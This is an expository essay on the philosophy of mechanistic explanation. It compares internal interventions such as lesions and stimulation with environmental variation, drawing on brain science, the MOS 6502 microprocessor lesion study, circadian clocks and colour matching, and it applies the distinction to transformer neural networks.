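# Studying a mechanism by intervening inside it and by varying its environment

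## What a mechanism is and two ways to experiment on one

In the life sciences, explaining something usually means describing the mechanism that produces it, such as the pump that keeps blood moving or the chain of reactions by which yeast turns sugar into alcohol. When the mechanism is unknown, researchers can experiment on it in two ways. They can change something inside the system and see what happens, or they can leave the inside alone, change the conditions around the system, and see what it does. Biologists and psychologists have long done both, and so do researchers who study artificial neural networks. The two kinds of experiment support different conclusions, and philosophers of science have spent some decades working out what each can show.

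William Bechtel, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, is a central figure in that work. He is one of the "new mechanists", who built their accounts from case studies of what biologists do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) traces the group's origins to programmes in the history and philosophy of science at Chicago and Pittsburgh in the 1970s. Bechtel and Abrahamsen observe in *Explanation* (2005) that biologists seldom explain an event by deriving it from a law of nature, which is what much earlier philosophy took explanation to be. For example, cells store the energy from food in a molecule called ATP, and there is a reliable upper limit on how much ATP they make for the oxygen they use. One could call that limit a law, but a biologist would still want to know why it holds, and for that she needs the series of reactions that makes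 the ATP. Bechtel and Abrahamsen also searched the titles of journal articles and found 302 that combined "mechanism" with "protein synthesis" and none that combined "law" with it.

### Parts, operations and organization

Bechtel and Abrahamsen define a mechanism as "a structure performing a function" in virtue of its parts, their operations, and the organization of the whole. An operation is what a part does. Working together, the parts and operations are responsible for one or more phenomena, which are the regular behaviours of the whole system that someone wants to explain.

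The heart is an example of a mechanism. The phenomenon is that it pumps blood, and its main parts are four chambers, which contract and relax, and four valves, which stop blood from flowing backwards. On each side of the heart, blood flows from an atrium through a valve into a ventricle, then through another valve into an artery. The timing of the contractions matters as much as the layout of the parts. The two atria contract together, then the two ventricles contract together, and other parts, such as the pacemaker, control this sequence. If all four chambers contracted at once, the heart would pump very poorly despite having the same parts.

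A mechanism differs from a heap because it depends on how its parts are arranged. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a sandpile with a mantle clock. The mass of the pile is the sum of the masses of its grains, however they are arranged, while the clock works only if its gears are in the right places and turn at the right rates. Even a complete list of a mechanism's parts is therefore far from explaining how it works.

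The phenomenon comes first in all of this because it settles what belongs to the mechanism. A heart also makes a thumping sound, and someone explaining the sound would care about the snap of the valves and very little about where the blood goes next. One organ can house several mechanisms, with different boundaries. (Many later philosophers drop the word "function" from the definition, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so as to admit mechanisms that serve no end. For experimental purposes little hangs on it.)

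A researcher has to work out what a mechanism's parts and operations are. Bechtel and the philosopher Robert Richardson called this task decomposition. Structural decomposition divides the system into parts, and functional decomposition divides its activity into simpler operations. The two are often the work of different people in different fields. Early in the twentieth century, the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann divided the cerebral cortex into areas by their neuron types and the thickness of their layers, without knowing what most of the areas did. Biochemists studying fermentation, by contrast, identified its main reactions before they could isolate the enzymes that carry them out.

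Researchers want to divide a system into working parts, which perform operations that explain what the whole does. Bechtel and Abrahamsen borrow the philosopher Carl Craver's point that anything could be diced into cubes, but the cubes would not perform such operations. Researchers can tell that they have found working parts through localization, which means assigning an operation to the part that performs it. The history of the Golgi apparatus, a structure inside cells, shows why localization matters. In 1949 the biologists Albert Claude and George Palade still argued that the structure did not exist in living cells, and they supported this by producing lookalikes from materials much like the stains used to prepare cells for the microscope. Palade later found that newly made proteins travel to the Golgi area, where the cell concentrates them into small packages for export. Serious doubt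 about the structure's existence ended once its function was known.

Researchers localize operations, and an operation is usually much smaller than a task. In *The Epistemology of Evidence in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Bechtel quotes the neuroscientists Steven Petersen and Julie Fiez, who say that there is no "tennis forehand area" in the brain. A forehand draws on many areas, each contributing something simpler. Bechtel adds that research often begins by mistakenly attributing a whole ability to one area, and that this mistake can be productive because the discovery of further areas leads researchers to break the ability down into simpler operations.

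### Why the surroundings belong to the inquiry

A full account of a mechanism's parts, operations and organization can still leave out the conditions under which it runs. Bechtel and Abrahamsen give the example of yeast cells, which carry out fermentation only when glucose and a molecule called ADP are available and oxygen is not. A biochemist could describe every enzyme in the pathway correctly and still be unable to predict whether a given flask of yeast will make alcohol. If she kept all her flasks full of oxygen, she might never see fermentation or suspect that the pathway existed. Bechtel and Abrahamsen therefore think it crucial to identify the external conditions and explore how varying them changes what the mechanism does.

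The list of external circumstances includes ADP, even though ADP is inside the cell. ADP is what remains of ATP after a cell has spent some of the energy stored there, so its level depends on what the rest of the cell is doing. It can therefore be external to the fermentation mechanism while still being inside the yeast. "Inside" and "outside" are relative to the mechanism under study, and the border need not be a membrane or a skull. On closer study, what looks like environment often turns out to be a larger mechanism that contains the first one, as the circulatory system contains the heart. *Comments on William Bechtel's “Looking down, around, and up”* (2009) raises the possibility that internal organization is so tightly linked to external context that one has to consider both together.

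### Where to intervene and where to measure

The boundary makes it possible to define the two kinds of experiment exactly. In an internal intervention, the researcher removes, silences, stimulates or replaces a part or an operation and keeps the inputs and surroundings the same. In an environmental intervention, the researcher changes the inputs or surroundings and leaves the parts untouched.

An environmental intervention leaves a mechanism "untouched" only in the sense that any changes inside the system happen through its ordinary response to its conditions. Oxygen, for example, alters a great deal inside a yeast cell, and climbing a flight of stairs makes the heart beat faster. An internal intervention bypasses the system's ordinary response, so it can put the system into a state that no environment would have produced.

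In *Aligning Multiple Research Techniques in Cognitive Neuroscience* (2002), Bechtel describes inhibiting or exciting a component and inferring its contribution from the effect on the whole system. He contrasts this with recording a component's activity during different tasks. The advice to vary external circumstances comes from his paper with Abrahamsen. This report uses "internal intervention" and "environmental intervention" as shorthand for comparing the two ideas, but the distinction is not taken from either paper.

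The philosopher James Woodward gave "intervention" a stricter sense. Roughly, he holds that one thing causes another if intervening on the first could change the second, and that a proper intervention affects the second only through the first. A drug that slows the heart's pacemaker and also widens the arteries is not a proper intervention for studying how the pacemaker affects blood pressure, because widening the arteries also changes blood pressure.

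Where the researcher intervenes is one choice, and where she measures is another. Together they give four kinds of experiment.

| | Measure inside | Measure outside |
|---|---|---|
| **Intervene inside** | Block one reaction in fermentation and identify the compound that builds up behind the block | Destroy the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between eye and cortex, and test whether the animal can see |
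| **Intervene outside** | Show an animal bars of light and record the firing of single cells in its visual cortex | Deprive yeast of oxygen and measure the alcohol it makes |

Blocking a reaction is a standard way to find the intermediate steps of a chemical pathway, as Bechtel notes in the lecture *Introducing a Philosophical Stance*. Destroying a piece of the brain and testing the animal's abilities is a lesion study, which is the oldest of the four techniques in brain research. The neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did the experiment with bars of light. They first showed their animals circular spots, which had worked on cells earlier in the visual pathway, but got little response. Then the edge of a glass slide they were putting into the projector cast a faint straight shadow on the retina, and the cell they were recording from fired rapidly. They went on to find cells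 that responded only to lines at particular places and angles. Their lucky discovery shows a limit of the experiments in the bottom row of the table, since an experimenter who varies the environment may not think to try the conditions that matter.

Philosophers have paid particular attention to two of the four cells, because experiments of those kinds connect a part with the behaviour of the whole. Carl Craver, using the neuroscience of spatial memory as his case, sorted such experiments into interference, additive and activation strategies. In an interference experiment, the researcher disrupts a component and observes the organism. In an additive experiment, she boosts the component instead. In an activation experiment, she gives the organism a task and observes the component. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for such results to show that something is a component.

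Recording means measuring what goes on inside a system without changing it, so it is not an intervention of either kind. It fills the left-hand column of the table only when it accompanies a change somewhere. Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex were part of an experiment because they controlled what the animal saw. If the animal had been looking at nothing in particular, they would have had only a recording. Even with a controlled stimulus, Bechtel cautions, a cell that fires in response may simply be passing information along while the processing happens elsewhere. He also stresses that biologists' techniques for gathering evidence often alter what they are studying, sometimes in ways nobody understands. For example, a century after Camillo Golgi introduced the silver stain that made single neurons visible, it was still unclear why it stains only a few of the neurons in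 a sample.

### The inside and the environment of a neural network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights through small corrections over a great many examples, and they then stay fixed in ordinary use. For each input, the network combines the input with the weights to compute a new set of numbers, called activations, and it computes the output from the last of these.

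Most current research of this kind concerns language models, and nearly all of those are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, set out the anatomy. The input is text, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. A layer has two main components. One is a set of attention heads working in parallel, each of which moves information between positions in the text, so that the numbers at a pronoun, say, can come to reflect the name it refers to. The other is a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. If *h*ₙ stands for that total after layer *n*,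 and *a*ₙ and *m*ₙ for what the layer's attention heads and its MLP contribute, then, leaving aside a rescaling step,

*h*ₙ = *h*ₙ₋₁ + *a*ₙ + *m*ₙ

After the last layer, the network converts the total into a probability for every possible next token. Software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

Transformers are convenient to experiment on because each component adds its output to a running total. The final total is the original input numbers plus every component's contribution, so a researcher can delete one contribution and let the rest of the computation proceed. Later contributions will change, though, because each component computes its own from the total it receives.

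Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" much as Bechtel and Abrahamsen do, to mean how activations and the transformations applied to them are organized to produce a behaviour. The problem of the cubes arises here too. Many neurons, the individual units of the network, respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, even though a neuron looks like a natural part. Designers chose to divide the network into attention heads and layers, and researchers have to find out whether these are working parts for a given behaviour.

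The boundary is easier to draw in a neural network than in a cell. A network's output can be written as *f*θ(*x*), where *f* is the function the network computes, θ is its weights and *x* is its input. The inside consists of θ and all the activations computed on the way to the output, and the environment is whatever reaches the network through *x*. Changing *x* is therefore an environmental intervention, and changing θ or overwriting an activation mid-computation is an internal one. Recording comes close to the ideal, because copying an activation to a file doesn't change the computation. The harder problem is access, since anyone who can type to a model can vary its input, but the companies that run models often don't let outsiders see or alter the activations. Barez and colleagues define behavioural study as the study of input–output pairs, which is the bottom right cell of the table. The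 other three cells all require access to the inside of the network.

Everything in the model's input is environment, including a few cases that look ambiguous. Changing one word of the prompt, the text a user types, can change activations in every layer, but the prompt is still environment because those changes come from the model's ordinary processing, as changes in the heart do when a person climbs stairs. A system prompt is a block of standing instructions that a company or developer places before the user's text. It is also environment, because it enters as tokens through *x* and doesn't change the weights, though it can seem like a setting of the machine because it stays in force for the whole conversation and the user may never see it. Documents or search results that software inserts into the text are environment too, as are the model's own earlier sentences once they are part of the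 input for the next token.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, is an internal intervention because it changes the model's weights, even though the experimenter supplies only text. It is imprecise because the experimenter picks the examples but the training procedure determines which weights change, and the changes may spread over the whole network. Barez and colleagues point out that when weights change, the mechanism behind a behaviour may change while the measured behaviour stays the same, so comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is strictly a comparison of two systems.

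The classification depends on the phenomenon being explained, as it did with ADP. Fine-tuning alters the mechanism if the aim is to explain how a finished network answers questions. If the aim is to explain how networks learn, the training procedure is part of the mechanism and the training examples are its environment.

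## Intervening on the parts: what removing or stimulating a component shows

The most direct way to intervene inside a system is to remove a part and see what the system can no longer do. Researchers may not do this to people just to learn something, so much of what they know about the human brain comes from patients with a lesion, which is damage to a particular region. Bechtel's classic example is LeBorgne, whom the French surgeon Paul Broca met in April 1861. LeBorgne had been in hospital for twenty years and had lost his speech except for some sounds and a few words, including "tan", which became his nickname. Later he lost feeling on his right side and the use of his right leg, and Broca saw him because gangrene had set in there. He died a week later. At the autopsy Broca found a large lesion centred on one fold of the left frontal lobe, and he argued that this fold was the seat of articulate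 speech.

Researchers still reason from damage to function much as Broca did. With P for the part, B for the behaviour and O for an operation, the argument goes like this:

1. The damage removed P and left everything else as it was.
2. B then failed, because P was missing.
3. So the intact system needs P to produce B.
4. What P contributes to B is O.
5. So P performs O.

Lesions can supply evidence for the first three lines, though that evidence is less secure than it may seem. The fourth line needs a different kind of evidence, and this need is easy to overlook.

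### From a lesion to a necessary part

Broca could not be sure which damage had taken away LeBorgne's speech. He saw the brain only after death, when the lesion had had two decades to spread, and he had to argue at length about where it had been when LeBorgne had lost only his speech. Scanners now show lesions in living patients, but brain areas have no sharp borders, and Bechtel notes that the regions different researchers call "Broca's area" sometimes don't overlap. According to *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, natural lesions with lasting effects also tend to be very large. This makes it hard to tell which part of the damage matters.

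Even a small, well-placed lesion can stop an operation that another region performs. It may cut off the input or feedback that region needs to work. For example, destroying the heart's pacemaker disrupts the beating of chambers whose muscle is healthy. Bechtel thinks lesion studies alone cannot rule out this possibility, and that researchers also have to measure what each region does in an undamaged brain.

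Brains also change after damage, which makes the effects of a lesion harder to interpret. The remaining regions alter how they work, and a patient sometimes regains a lost ability. If someone loses speech after a stroke and speaks again a year later, the damaged region was necessary for speech at the time, given how the rest of the brain was then working, but it is hard to claim more than that. Researchers can limit the problem by making the lesion temporary. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a strong magnetic field at the scalp disrupts the tissue just beneath it, and the researcher can test the subject before the brain reorganizes.

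Even before an intervention, some behaviours may have more than one system that can produce them. Neuroscientists call this degeneracy. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* describes how researchers once hoped to find the necessary and sufficient regions for each task by combining lesion studies with brain imaging. Because of degeneracy, they had to consider that some tasks might have no such regions.

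If an animal still does B after losing P, the surviving parts are enough to produce B, but P may have contributed a lot to B before it was removed. The neuroscientist Grobstein argued that lesions can prove only that the surviving parts are enough. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* partly disagrees, holding that if a deficit persists over time and is consistent across people, one can infer that the region was necessary. That seems right, but necessity must then be established case by case, with observations across patients and over months, which a single autopsy cannot provide.

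### From a necessary part to an operation

Even if the first three lines of the argument hold, and speech did depend on the fold that Broca identified, Bechtel observes that Broca had assigned the area a task without finding an operation. In a closely integrated system, losing any one component may stop the whole activity, so the stoppage is little evidence of what that component was doing.

The psychologist Richard Gregory illustrated the mistake with a radio. Removing a transistor may make the radio hum, but that doesn't mean the transistor's job was to suppress hum. The hum comes from the remaining parts, now connected in a way that nobody designed. To find out what the transistor did, one has to ask how a working radio turns a signal into sound and which step the transistor could have carried out. Engineers can answer that because they chose each part for what it does, whereas biologists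 have to guess at the operations and then test their guesses.

Tyler Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes a result similar to Gregory's hum in larval zebrafish, which swim to hold their place in a current. Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues moved a striped pattern under the fish to imitate flowing water, recorded which neurons were active, and then destroyed small groups of them with a laser. Destroying cells that help to start bouts of swimming made the fish swim less vigorously, as expected. But when the researchers destroyed cells in an area thought to be important for swimming and posture, the fish swam more often. Concluding from this that the area suppresses swimming would repeat the mistake about the radio.

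Researchers can better identify what a part does by looking at what a lesion spares. The surgeon William Scoville removed much of the inner temporal lobes, including the hippocampus, from a patient known as HM to stop his epilepsy. Afterwards HM could not form lasting new memories, so the hippocampus seemed to help form them. He still remembered events from many years before, so old memories could not be stored there. He had also lost memories from the few years just before the surgery, which suggests that transferring a memory out of the hippocampus takes a long time. Randall O'Reilly and James McClelland later proposed that the hippocampus stores new information for a while and trains the cortex by replaying it.

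This is a hypothesis about an operation, which makes it much better than "the hippocampus does memory". But it draws support from the unusual wiring of the hippocampus and from mathematical models as well as from HM's losses. Other researchers dispute it, and many of them think the hippocampus mainly encodes the layout of places.

### Stimulation as the counterpart of removal

An experimenter can also stimulate a part, for example with a small current from an electrode or with optogenetics, in which light controls neurons genetically altered to respond to it. Removal tests whether a behaviour can happen without the part, while stimulation tests whether activity in the part can cause or change the behaviour. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of research on the auditory cortex, gives an example from monkeys that had learned to sort sounds into categories. When researchers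 stimulated cells in one region, the monkeys' judgements shifted towards the category that matched the frequency those cells preferred. Stimulating another region had no such effect.

Stimulating a part can show that it is sufficient for an effect only in a system where the other parts work, although stimulation is often called a test of sufficiency and removal a test of necessity. Pressing a doorbell button rings the bell only if the wiring is sound, and stimulating a brain region works only if the rest of the brain can respond. Stimulation alone also leaves the same gap as removal, because it can show that a part affects the outcome without showing what the part does. The doorbell button, for example, triggers the sound but does not make it. The monkey experiment tells us more than most because the direction of the shift was predictable from what the cells respond to, which is a clue to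 the information they carry.

Removing a region and stimulating it can lead to different conclusions about its role. Several studies had argued that the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, is not necessary for retrieving memories. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* points out that anyone who relied on those studies could have overlooked the region's ability to trigger retrieval. Both findings can hold if the brain has another way to retrieve the memory, since "not necessary" means only that the animal could retrieve it without the region in that experiment.

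### Single and double dissociation

Much of the best lesion work compares two tasks. In a single dissociation, damage to one region impairs task A but largely spares task B. The natural interpretation is that the region performs an operation that A needs and B does not, but A may simply be harder. If both tasks use the same region and A demands more of it, mild damage will impair A first, and worse damage would impair B as well.

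A double dissociation adds a second patient, or group of patients, with damage somewhere else that impairs B and spares A. Difficulty alone can't explain both impairments, because A would have to be both harder and easier than B. Neuropsychologists have therefore often treated a double dissociation as compelling evidence that the brain performs the two tasks separately. Researchers can also use the comparison to look for the operations behind each task, by asking which steps the tasks share and which they don't.

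Work on artificial neural networks weakened the argument. In *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, Hinton and Shallice (1991) damaged different parts of a small network that turned a word's spelling into a pattern standing for its meaning. They wanted to imitate deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage. Patients may read "river" as "ocean" (an example from *Deep Dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice, 1993) and may also confuse words that look alike. The network produced this mixture of errors more or less wherever it was damaged, although one might expect damage near the meanings to cause errors of meaning and damage near the spellings to cause visual errors. Damage near the output, where the meanings are, sometimes caused purely visual errors.

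Bechtel cites their network among the evidence that damage can produce a double dissociation even in a single system known to have no separate subsystems for the two tasks. David Plaut later produced a double dissociation between abstract and concrete words. Damaging one pathway mainly impaired performance on abstract words and damaging another mainly impaired it on concrete ones, but random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit.

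A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose four units each send a signal to two tasks, A and B, and a task succeeds if its signals add up to at least 6. The units contribute 3, 3, 1 and 1 to task A, and 1, 1, 3 and 3 to task B, so each task normally gets 8. Removing the first unit leaves A with 5 and B with 7, so only B succeeds. Removing the last unit leaves A with 7 and B with 5, so only A succeeds. This is a double dissociation, yet every unit serves both tasks in the same way, by adding its signal to a total, and the units differ only in how much they contribute to each task.

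In *Double Dissociation*, the philosopher Martin Davies sensibly concludes that the argument from a double dissociation to separate modules was always an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. Neural networks have added possible explanations, so anyone who favours separate modules now has to show that they explain the whole pattern of results better than graded damage to one system would.

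### Bechtel's tests for artifacts

Scientists also argue over whether a result is an artifact, meaning that it comes from the way the experimenter intervened and does not reflect the phenomenon. They usually can't settle this by working out how the technique affects the system, because they adopt new techniques well before anyone understands them, as they did with Golgi's stain. Bechtel finds that they instead judge the evidence by whether it shows a definite pattern that others can repeat, agrees with results from other techniques, and fits a theory they find plausible.

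The history of Broca's area illustrates these tests. Before Broca, the physician Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud had used anatomical evidence from patients to argue that speech depends on the frontal lobes. Critics dismissed the claim because they saw no reliable pattern. Some patients with frontal damage spoke normally, and others had lost their speech without such damage. Broca then gathered more cases and narrowed the claim to the left side of the brain. Exceptions kept appearing, but his claim gained support over time, partly because it was plausible that an area close to the regions controlling speech movements would be involved in speech. Carl Wernicke later linked a different problem, difficulty understanding language, to damage in the temporal lobe, and both areas could then fit into a larger account of language.

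Bechtel gives less weight to agreement between techniques than textbooks do. Scientists want a new technique mainly for results that the old ones can't produce, so they can't check those results against the old techniques. They also often adjust a new technique until its results match those of an old one, so the match is no longer independent evidence. Bechtel considers the pattern of the results and their fit with theory especially important.

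Fit with theory can mislead, though. People doubted Bouillaud partly because they believed, as Descartes had, that the mind is a unity and so could not have separate faculties in separate places. That theory was plausible at the time, but Bouillaud's claim turned out to be roughly right.

### The microprocessor experiment

These methods are hard to evaluate on the brain because nobody has the right answer to check them against. One solution is to try them on a machine that people already understand. Brown's *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) imagines a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers that have been hit with hammers. She picks out the few whose only problem is video output and finds that they all have damaged video cards. She rightly concludes that the card is necessary for the display, but she still doesn't know how a computer works.

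Jonas and Kording (2017) actually carried out a version of this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, which is almost identical to the one in Atari's early games console. A group called Visual6502 had already dissolved the casings of such chips, photographed the chips under a microscope, and mapped their 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) and the connections between them. The resulting simulation is accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it, and treated each game as if it were one behaviour of an animal.

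Textbooks already explain how a processor works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers held in two small stores called registers. Its arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. If the methods of neuroscience worked on the chip, they should have led to something like this description.

In the lesion study, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

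| Games that no longer started | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors on the chip.)

The 186 transistors that each stopped a single game belong to simple circuits such as adders and have no special connection with any game. For this reason, Jonas and Kording call the usual inference, that some of them are Donkey Kong transistors, "grossly misleading". *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) explains that the transistors carry out generic operations that one program happens to use and another does not.

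The result is especially useful because most of the usual explanations for a failed inference don't apply. The experimenters knew exactly which transistor they had disabled. The chip doesn't heal or reorganize itself, and it behaves the same way every time, so the results pass Bechtel's test of repeatability. The game does depend on the transistor, but inferring what the transistor does from that dependence still fails. A double dissociation wouldn't help either. If losing one transistor stopped only Donkey Kong and losing another stopped only Space Invaders, it would still be wrong to conclude that the chip has separate modules for the two games.

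Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor by forcing its input high, which left it permanently switched on. This is closer to jamming a switch than to removing it, and it can disturb other circuits on the same wire. Some of the 1,560 lesions that stopped every game may have done so by interfering with other parts, so the count may overstate the importance of what those transistors normally do.

Other standard methods did little better. Some transistors were most active when the last pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, much as some neurons respond most to a certain stimulus. But these transistors had no direct role in setting the brightness. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions found some real connections and missed others. A method that summarizes the activity of all the transistors at once picked out the chip's clock signal and the signal for reading and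 writing memory. Both signals are part of the chip's design, but finding them reveals little about how the chip processes information.

Jonas and Kording concluded that these methods find interesting structure without revealing how the processor is organized, and that more data of the same kind would not help. They warn against generalizing from processors and acknowledge that a large mammalian brain has far more functional specialization than the chip, so the methods may not fail equally on brains. A lesion should be more informative where a region really is specialized. In *Causal mapping of human brain function* (2022), Siddiqi, Kording and colleagues argue that lesions and stimulation allow causal inferences that brain imaging does not. This matters most to doctors looking for a place to treat, who can use the fact that changing a region changes a symptom even if nobody knows what operation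 the region performs.

### Replies to the microprocessor experiment

The main objection is that the games were a poor choice of behaviour. Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, point out that the data came from ten seconds of activity with nobody playing, which they don't count as behaviour. They also doubt that recording a complete game would have helped much, because Jonas and Kording had no hypothesis about what the chip needed to do. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study how the figures move, how the score changes and how the game responds to the joystick, before asking how the chip produces them.

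Krakauer and colleagues complain more broadly that when researchers use lesion and stimulation studies to say a circuit "is involved in" a behaviour, they often just restate the result in words that sound like an explanation. Someone might know exactly which cells are necessary and sufficient to trigger a behaviour and still be unable to program a robot to do it.

The objection is partly right, and Jonas and Kording concede some of it. They simulated only the start of each game because the simulator was too slow for anyone to play, and nobody had yet reconstructed the hardware for the joystick. But studying the play more closely would mainly have taught them about the games. The rules of Donkey Kong are in its program, which comes from outside the chip, while the chip itself carries out instructions and will run any other program written for it. So a more serious problem than the missing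 player is that the experimenters looked for the whole explanation of the games in the chip, when the chip and a program produce them together.

Benster objects instead that whether a game starts or crashes is a very coarse measure, and that destroying parts is only one way to intervene. An experimenter could set the voltages on a single transistor and watch its output, then do the same with a handful of transistors to discover the logic gates, and then move up to an adder. In this way she could work out what every module does and, with the wiring diagram, how the modules fit together. This is a good method for the chip, but Benster doubts that it carries over to the brain, because nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has such a hierarchy at all.

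*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes that researchers should aim for a summary of the computation that is both faithful and short. By that standard, a list of 3,510 transistors and the games that removing each one stops is a poor result, even if it is accurate, because it is about as long as a parts list and doesn't describe the computation.

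Jonas and Kording suggested improving the experiment by controlling what the chip was doing while they damaged it. The processor could repeat a single arithmetic operation at every step instead of running a game, which draws on many circuits at once. If removing a transistor then disrupted addition but not other instructions, that transistor would be a good candidate for part of an adder. The lesion would be the same as before, and the new information would come from changing the program, which is part of the chip's environment.

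## Varying the environment: what behaviour shows about hidden parts

Changing a system's conditions, as Jonas and Kording proposed to do with the chip's program, is useful even when nobody damages the system. It shows what a mechanism has to explain, including when the behaviour occurs, how strong it is, and where it stops. It also limits what the hidden operations could be, because a proposed mechanism has to produce the right behaviour in every condition anyone has tried.

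### Fixing the phenomenon

Androsthenes of Thasus, a captain in Alexander the Great's fleet, recorded the daily movement of the leaves of the tamarind tree. He could not have told by watching whether the tree has an internal clock or merely responds to the sun, because under natural daylight the leaves would move daily in either case. To distinguish these possibilities, experimenters in the twentieth century kept organisms in constant darkness or gave them light only at certain hours. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Decomposing, Recomposing, and Situating Circadian Mechanisms*, list what this work established. Daily rhythms continue without outside cues, with a period slightly different from 24 hours. Cues such as daylight reset them, and the period stays nearly the same across a wide range of temperatures.

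If a rhythm continues in the dark, sunlight is not driving it, so the organism must contain a clock. The finding about temperature is harder to explain. Chemical reactions in cells typically go about twice as fast when the temperature rises by 10°C, so a clock made of a simple chain of reactions would run far too fast on a warm day. Researchers therefore knew, before they had found any part of the clock, that its mechanism had to include something that offsets the effect of warmth.

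Finding the point where a behaviour breaks down also helps. People can easily wag both index fingers in parallel, both pointing left and then both right, if they do it slowly. Povich, in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, describes experiments in which the psychologist Scott Kelso had people do this in time with a metronome and then raised the pace. Beyond a certain rate, they unintentionally switched to a mirror-image pattern, with both fingers pointing inwards and then both outwards. People who began with the mirror-image pattern could continue it past that rate.

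Haken, Kelso and Bunz captured these results in an equation. Let φ be how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle, with φ = 0 for the mirror-image pattern and φ = π for the parallel one. Then

dφ/dt = −*a* sin φ − 2*b* sin 2φ

where the ratio *b*/*a* gets smaller as the fingers move faster. Suppose the fingers stray from the parallel pattern by a small amount ε. According to the equation, ε changes at the rate (*a* − 4*b*)ε, so the error dies away while *b*/*a* is above 1/4 and grows once it is below. Near the mirror-image pattern the rate is −(*a* + 4*b*)ε, and errors always die away. The equation contains nothing about nerves or muscles, but any account of the nerves and muscles has to produce a switch at high speed, and only in that direction.

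### Looking down, around and up

In *Looking down, around, and up* (2009), Bechtel argued that studying a mechanism's surroundings is part of explaining it. Looking down means decomposing the mechanism, as vision researchers did when they worked out what the areas of the visual cortex do. Looking around means finding out how the parts are organized. Researchers often first assume a simple sequence and then discover that later operations feed back on earlier ones. Looking up means studying the environment and the larger systems in which the mechanism works. The psychologist James Gibson did this for vision by asking what information is in the light that reaches a moving animal. Povich thinks philosophers have neglected upward-looking explanation.

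One reason to study a mechanism's environment is that the mechanism may not run at all in the wrong conditions. Fermentation, for example, may not run in a flask full of oxygen. Another reason is that the environment shows what an operation is for. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that the environment determines which computations a mechanism needs to perform, and that the mechanism may fail to perform them. A researcher who looked only at the parts could not recognize such a failure.

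*The visual Brain in Context*, the philosopher Denis Forest's comment on Bechtel's paper, develops one of Gibson's examples. When a person walks forward and looks straight ahead, the visible texture of the scene streams outwards from the point she is heading for. This pattern, called optic flow, depends on her direction and speed, and neurons in the cortical region MSTd respond to differences in it. A researcher could record from these neurons and learn exactly which patterns excite them without understanding why a brain would have them. To understand that, the researcher has to know that the patterns carry information about the person's own movement, which is a fact about light and surfaces.

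Forest also describes an illusion that revealed an unexpected link between the senses. In the parchment-skin illusion, people rub their hands together while an experimenter boosts the high frequencies in the sound they hear, and this changes what their hands feel. The effect suggests that the senses influence each other during processing, rather than working separately until the brain combines their results at the end. Recordings of brain activity support this. An unexpected touch on the hand increases the visual cortex's response to a flash of light in the same place, although researchers had long thought that the visual cortex dealt only with vision.

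Forest suggests in the published version, *Comments on William Bechtel's "Looking down, around, and up"*, that researchers may have to consider organization and context together. The body clock is a good test of this suggestion. In mammals the central clock is a small brain structure called the SCN. Welsh and colleagues separated individual SCN neurons in 1995 and found that they still kept time, with periods ranging from 21.25 to 26.25 hours. Researchers could therefore learn a great deal about the clock from isolated cells. But an animal keeps much closer to 24 hours than many of its cells do alone, because signals between the cells keep them in step. Bechtel and Abrahamsen conclude that the isolated cells provided only a first approximation. A weaker version of Forest's suggestion seems right, namely that researchers can study a part out of context but should expect to correct their account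 when they put the part back.

### Counting receptors by matching colours

Behaviour can sometimes reveal facts about a mechanism's parts. In the nineteenth century, it showed how many kinds of colour receptor the human eye has, about a hundred years before anyone could measure the receptors individually.

In a colour-matching experiment, a person looks at a disc split in half. One half shows a test light and the other shows a mixture of three fixed lights, called primaries, such as a red, a green and a blue. She adjusts the strength of each primary until the halves look the same. James Clerk Maxwell made careful measurements of this kind in the 1850s. People with normal colour vision can match any test light with three primaries but not with two, though they sometimes have to move a primary to the test side. The matching lights can be physically very different. For example, a mixture of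 red and green light can look exactly like a pure yellow.

To see why this points to three receptors, suppose that the eye has *n* types of receptor and that each type turns the light into a single number. It does this by weighting the energy at each wavelength by its sensitivity there and adding up the results. If *E*(λ) is the light's energy at wavelength λ, and *S*ᵢ(λ) is the sensitivity of receptor type *i*, its response is

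*r*ᵢ = ∫ *S*ᵢ(λ) *E*(λ) dλ

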